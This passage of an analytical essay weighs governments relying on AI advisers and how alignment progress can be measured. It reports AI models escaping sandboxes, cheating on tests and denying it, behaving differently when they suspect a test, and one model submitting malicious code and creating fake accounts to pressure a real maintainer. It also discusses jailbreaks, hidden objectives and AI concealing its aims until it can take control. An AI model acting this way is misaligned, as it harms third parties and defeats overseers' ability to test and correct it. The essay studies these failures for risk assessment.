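An AI adviser meets the first two conditions poorly. It has billions of internal numbers instead of 8,700 lines of code, and nobody can tell what it will recommend by reading them. The Swedish regulator could work out what margin Aas should have paid because others could repeat the calculation. Ministers can ask the adviser to explain a recommendation, but the explanation may leave out what produced the recommendation. A government could do better by using several narrow systems. A system that only classifies sewage samples is easier to test than one that also advises on war, though the narrower system would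 do less to reduce the other risks.

Reserves are possible but harder to provide. The money that covered Aas's losses came from members who were still solvent, but a bad enough AI failure might leave nobody able to cover the losses. Nasdaq also raised its margins afterwards, but nobody could make such a correction after an existential catastrophe. A society's reserves are mostly the resilience layer, such as food stores, shelters and people who can run a hospital or a power station without AI. These count only if they are separate from the AI, and a food store that depends on the adviser to decide when it opens is not. Clearing houses should demand more margin as a member's position grows, and by the same reasoning a government should keep larger reserves the more it relies on its AI.

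Governments could write rules now for what happens if the adviser fails, including who has the authority to declare it untrustworthy, which staff take over and how often those staff practise. The difficulty is knowing when to use them. When Aas missed a payment, it was clear that something was wrong, but a misaligned adviser might give excellent advice for years.

Even clear signs of failure may not be enough to make a government stop relying on an AI adviser. BIS describes a scenario, based on a French clearing house in 1974, in which a large member cannot pay and the clearing house puts off declaring a default because doing so would lose it money and damage its reputation. It lets the member keep trading in the hope that the member will find the money later. A government that had dismissed its virologists and missile-warning officers would have a similar reason to give its AI adviser another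 chance.

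## What progress on alignment has been measured

A government deciding whether to give its AI adviser more work, or another chance after a failure, needs to know how quickly researchers are making AI more trustworthy. Models of returns to effort, such as those described earlier, assume that each extra dollar or researcher removes some share of the risk. The record up to December 2026 contains many measurements, but few help estimate that share.

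### People and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 or so on governance, policy and advocacy, up from the 300 and 100 its author estimated in 2022. The number of technical staff grew by about 21 per cent a year. At that rate, it would double roughly every three and a half years and reach about 730 in 2026.

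The estimate is an intuitive guess based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Safety staff at the big companies are especially hard to count because many work on safety only some of the time. The estimated totals are 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter noticed that later revisions keep raising the totals for earlier years, and suggested that the true figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

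Spending is harder to estimate, since AI companies don't publish what they spend on alignment. Outside the companies, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025, and the British government launched an alignment research fund of £15 million that July. Assuming each of the 1,100 people in the count costs $250,000 a year, the annual total would be $275 million, excluding computing.

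These figures measure effort rather than results, and they don't show whether safety research is keeping up with the rest of AI. Another commenter thought that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If that number grew by 35 per cent a year and the number of safety researchers by 21 per cent, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would fall to a third of its starting level after ten years.

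### Better behaviour in tests

Some of the clearest improvement is in tests using a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported the improvement in November 2026, and a Help Net Security article that month gave the figures. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often its models used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November.

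A twelvefold fall within five months is large, but 3.1 per cent is still a high rate for a system that works all day. If opportunities were independent and similar to those in the test, a model with that rate would have a 50 per cent chance of going outside its sandbox at least once in 22 opportunities. Such opportunities are much rarer in ordinary work. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5 and found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. In those cases, the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal.

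There is also some evidence that particular training methods caused the improvements. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, all the severe incidents of one kind came from early versions of that model, before Anthropic had applied some of its most effective training. In one, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. This suggests that developers can sometimes reduce a known kind of misbehaviour quickly, even between versions of one model.

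Progress has not been steady. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was slightly less well aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview, and then that Opus 5 was better aligned than Mythos 5. Other companies' models have problems too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

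Developers have also made models harder to misuse. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about fortyfold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A universal jailbreak is a single trick that defeats a model's safeguards against many kinds of forbidden request. The testers could still get past the protections of every system. The extra hours might stop a careless amateur, but probably not a determined group that needs to succeed only once.

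Models can become more dangerous even as their behavior improves. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, quotes the company as calling the model both the best-aligned it had released and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If a new adviser's decisions were half as likely to be harmful, but ministers gave it three times as many decisions with serious consequences, the expected number of harmful ones would rise by half.

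The rate of misbehaviour in the sandbox test fell by 92 per cent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but this result can't be used to calculate the tractability of alignment as a whole. The test covers one kind of misbehaviour in one setting, and nobody knows what fraction of the whole problem that is. If the number of technical safety staff grew at its usual rate, it rose by about 8 per cent between the two models. Dividing 92 by 8 gives a tractability of 11.5, which implies, absurdly, that 9 per cent more staff would have solved alignment completely.

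### Models that suspect a test

Test results are useful only if models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. A language model can often tell that a test scenario is artificial, because the company in it has an implausible name or the temptation is too convenient. This ability is called evaluation awareness. In an AISI test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

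A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought, so Anthropic uses tools that read the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test has affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results from the company's automated audits, which appear here beside the sandbox results from a different test.

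| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test affected a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

The newest model behaves about as well as Opus 5.5 in the sandbox, but awareness of being tested affects its choices more often. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

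How often a model suspects a test could greatly change what an overall misbehaviour rate of 3.1 per cent implies. Suppose, as the worst case, that the model never goes outside its sandbox when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 43 per cent of scenarios, it misbehaves in 5.4 per cent of the rest. If it suspects one in 96 per cent, it misbehaves in about 78 per cent of the rest. Neither suspicion rate comes from the sandbox test, and a model that suspects a test may still misbehave in it, so the true correction could be small, but the overall rate alone can't rule out a large one.

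Researchers can try to measure how much suspecting a test changes a model's behavior by suppressing the internal activity that goes with the suspicion. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, deception and important omissions increased slightly more than they had in previous models, but the company called the effect modest overall. This is some reassurance that the good results don't mostly depend on the model suspecting a test. But the method works only on awareness that researchers know how to find, and it would have to be repeated for every new model.

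Evaluation awareness extends across companies and countries. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee, which weakens one way that developers could make up for less reliable tests, watching models at work.

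### The first critical try

Misleading tests matter most if people get only one chance. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Above some level of ability, a misaligned AI could kill everyone or permanently take control.
2. If the first AI above that level is misaligned, nobody will be able to correct the mistake and try again.
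3. Until then, researchers can experiment only on systems that are too weak to do this.
4. Methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the stronger one, because the conditions will be different.

The last step matters most. An AI with bad aims has a reason to behave well while people can still retrain it or switch it off, and loses that reason once they can't. Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks that with unlimited attempts, people might solve it as they have solved other hard engineering problems, by failing and working out why.

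The usual reply is that people can learn from smaller failures. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that people can still learn things before the critical try, even if they have to succeed on it. For example, the first crew to land on the Moon had only one chance to survive the landing, but earlier Apollo crews had already tested most of the equipment in space. If AI improves gradually, the first system that could destroy humanity may be only slightly more capable than one people have already used and studied.

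Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that an AI, unlike a spacecraft, might perform well in tests because it expects to be deployed. So the disagreement is largely about whether the failures that would matter on the critical try also appear earlier, in a form that people recognise and can correct.

### What the 2026 incidents taught

AISI had a serious failure of its own in July 2026, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

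AISI then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. More instruction in what counts as harm would probably not have prevented the attacks, because the model could already recognise the harm.

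People learned from this. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October it could resume most of its work. Newer Claude models also attacked less often in the replayed scenario, which is consistent with developers learning from failures.

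But the newer models also output more statements that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because Anthropic had trained them better, because they detected the test, or both. The follow-up can't fully separate these explanations. The result is encouraging for this kind of attack, but a test that models increasingly detect is weak evidence of how a system would behave when it detects a real chance to win.

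The incident also shows that people can learn about a failure and still not prevent it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it said that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to do what a user wanted, and that the model seemed to be aware that these actions were wrong. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed this incident and some related ones on a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in earlier reports.

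People also have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during tests built by an outside partner, whose system was connected to the internet by mistake. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. That search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as severe.

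Although models were scoring better on many tests, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company did so because these failures had made it less certain.

On this evidence, Christiano's reply works fairly well for recklessness. Models are already reckless at today's level of ability, when people can still survive the results, study them and train against them. The incidents provide almost no evidence about an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take control, because Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task and its operators could stop it at any time.

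Other existential risks also allow no second try, but small disease outbreaks reveal more about large ones than weak AI does about strong AI. A virus can't recognise an experiment and spread less during it, whereas an AI might recognise a test and behave differently. A society that relies on AI for protection against several dangers therefore trades some risks with fairly reliable warnings for one whose warnings may be misleading. A government can reduce this disadvantage by extending the AI's powers slowly and keeping the ability to take them back, so that it can recover from a failure at any step before the last.

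### Using AI to do alignment research

If a few hundred or a thousand researchers are too few, AI might do much of the work, and it already does some. In Anthropic's search for further incidents, software picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. At one minute per transcript, one person would have needed about 85 years of full-time work to review them, and all 600 technical safety staff in the 2025 count would have needed about seven weeks.

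AI can also look for better training methods, as Chen and colleagues showed when their agents made progress on ten kinds of alignment failure. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. It did judge the model substantially better than an earlier Claude model on verifiable tasks, where a program or a person can readily check the result.

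Alignment research is partly verifiable. An agent can check whether a new training method lowers a model's sycophancy score, but it is harder to tell whether the model has become more honest or only better at recognising the test. An agent that tries hundreds of methods and keeps the one with the best score could unintentionally select for test recognition. Testing the winning method on scenarios the agent has never seen would help, as long as the model doesn't recognise those as tests too.

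An AI model that does alignment research may be untrustworthy. A model that cheats on a cybersecurity task and then denies it might also cheat on an alignment experiment and report success. Human scientists can repeat the most important experiments, but if they have to repeat every experiment, AI saves much less labour. Having a different model check the work helps less than it might seem, because models tend to make the same errors.

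Even if AIs that do research were trustworthy, they might not give alignment an advantage over capabilities. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, researchers will have done the same amount of safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of ability as they would have without the speedup, but with fewer months to think about it. If it speeds up capabilities research by a factor of 1.9 and safety research by only 1.5, they will have done about a fifth less safety work by then.

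A developer could correct this by giving safety research more than its usual share of AI labour, but it would then make its products more slowly than it could, while its competitors might not slow down. So AI labour can make alignment more responsive to effort, but only if someone decides to use it for alignment.

### Asteroids and nuclear weapons

Progress on some other existential risks is easier to measure. Astronomers had catalogued about 40,000 near-Earth asteroids by late 2025. NASA estimates that these include roughly 95 per cent of all those more than a kilometre across, which could cause a global disaster, but fewer than half of those over 140 metres, which could destroy a region.

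The count of discovered asteroids measures the danger unusually directly. Ord's *The Precipice* puts the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids and calculated that none will hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The remaining danger comes from the undiscovered 5%, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 120,000. Finding half of those and showing that they will also miss would halve that chance.

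Even this count is an imperfect measure of existential risk. It leaves out comets from the outer Solar System, which may give little warning, and most impacts of this size would probably not end civilisation. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids and comets at only about 1 in a million over the century, which makes it one of the smallest existential risks as well as one of the best measured.

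Nuclear warheads can also be counted, though less exactly. The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate, a fall of more than four fifths. Of the 2025 total, 9,614 were in military stockpiles and most of the rest were awaiting dismantlement. These numbers depend partly on what governments disclose. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases in 2020, and New START, the treaty that provided for the visits, expired in February 2026.

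A four-fifths cut in warheads does not mean that the existential risk from nuclear war has fallen by the same proportion. The number of warheads limits how bad a war could be, but the chance of a war depends more on political crises, false alarms and how quickly leaders have to decide. In 1995, when the arsenals were already shrinking, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. Halving each side's warheads would have done little to prevent that mistake.

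The warhead count is still useful for deciding where to put effort. Governments can use it to check whether countries have removed the warheads they agreed to remove under a treaty, and a return to 70,000 would clearly be dangerous. But it measures only one cause of the risk, and people have to use judgement to assess the others.

### Whether alignment has a comparable measure

Alignment has no equivalent of the asteroid catalogue. Astronomers can estimate how much of their search remains because they know roughly how many large asteroids are near the Earth, and that number hardly changes from one century to the next. Alignment researchers can count the failures they have found, but they don't know how many kinds exist or which could cause a catastrophe, and new models can bring new kinds of failure.

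Measured rates also depend heavily on what is counted. Mythos 5 did something seriously wrong in nine of the 43 runs of AISI's test, or 21 per cent. Anthropic's search found four severe incidents, a rate of one in 120 million transcripts, but about 98 per cent of those transcripts contained no sign of internet access. The two rates describe different models in different situations, and neither is the chance that an AI adviser would betray the government that relied on it.

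More testing would not be enough to measure very small risks. If a new model behaved perfectly in 43 runs, its true failure rate could still be nearly 7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million perfect runs, and those runs would have to resemble the situations in which the model might do catastrophic harm.

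For these reasons, developers argue for the safety of their models instead of calculating it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a chain of claims about misalignment. It calls unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", and rates existing safeguards as "somewhat likely" to prevent the worst harm if such misalignment occurs. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

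Such words can cover a wide range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 5 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, the remaining chance of catastrophe from this source is 2 per cent. If they mean 1 and 75 per cent, it is 0.25 per cent. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low, but says such assessments ultimately rest on impressions. The assessments also don't include an estimate of *a*, which concerns a society that has handed over much of its protection to AI. A government can't tell from a rating of "low" whether *a* is below a limit such as 7.3 per cent.

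Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed from how often new surveys find ones already in the catalogue. The closest equivalent in alignment may be to secretly train a model to have a bad goal and see whether auditors discover it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of their four teams found the hidden goal, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not.

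If auditors found 95 per cent of a wide range of planted flaws, a government would have some reason to think they had also found most of the flaws that arose by accident. But accidental flaws may be harder to find than those researchers know how to plant, and four teams examining one model is far too small a sample to estimate a rate. Auditors would also have to repeat the exercise with each new generation of models, since a more capable model might hide its aims better.
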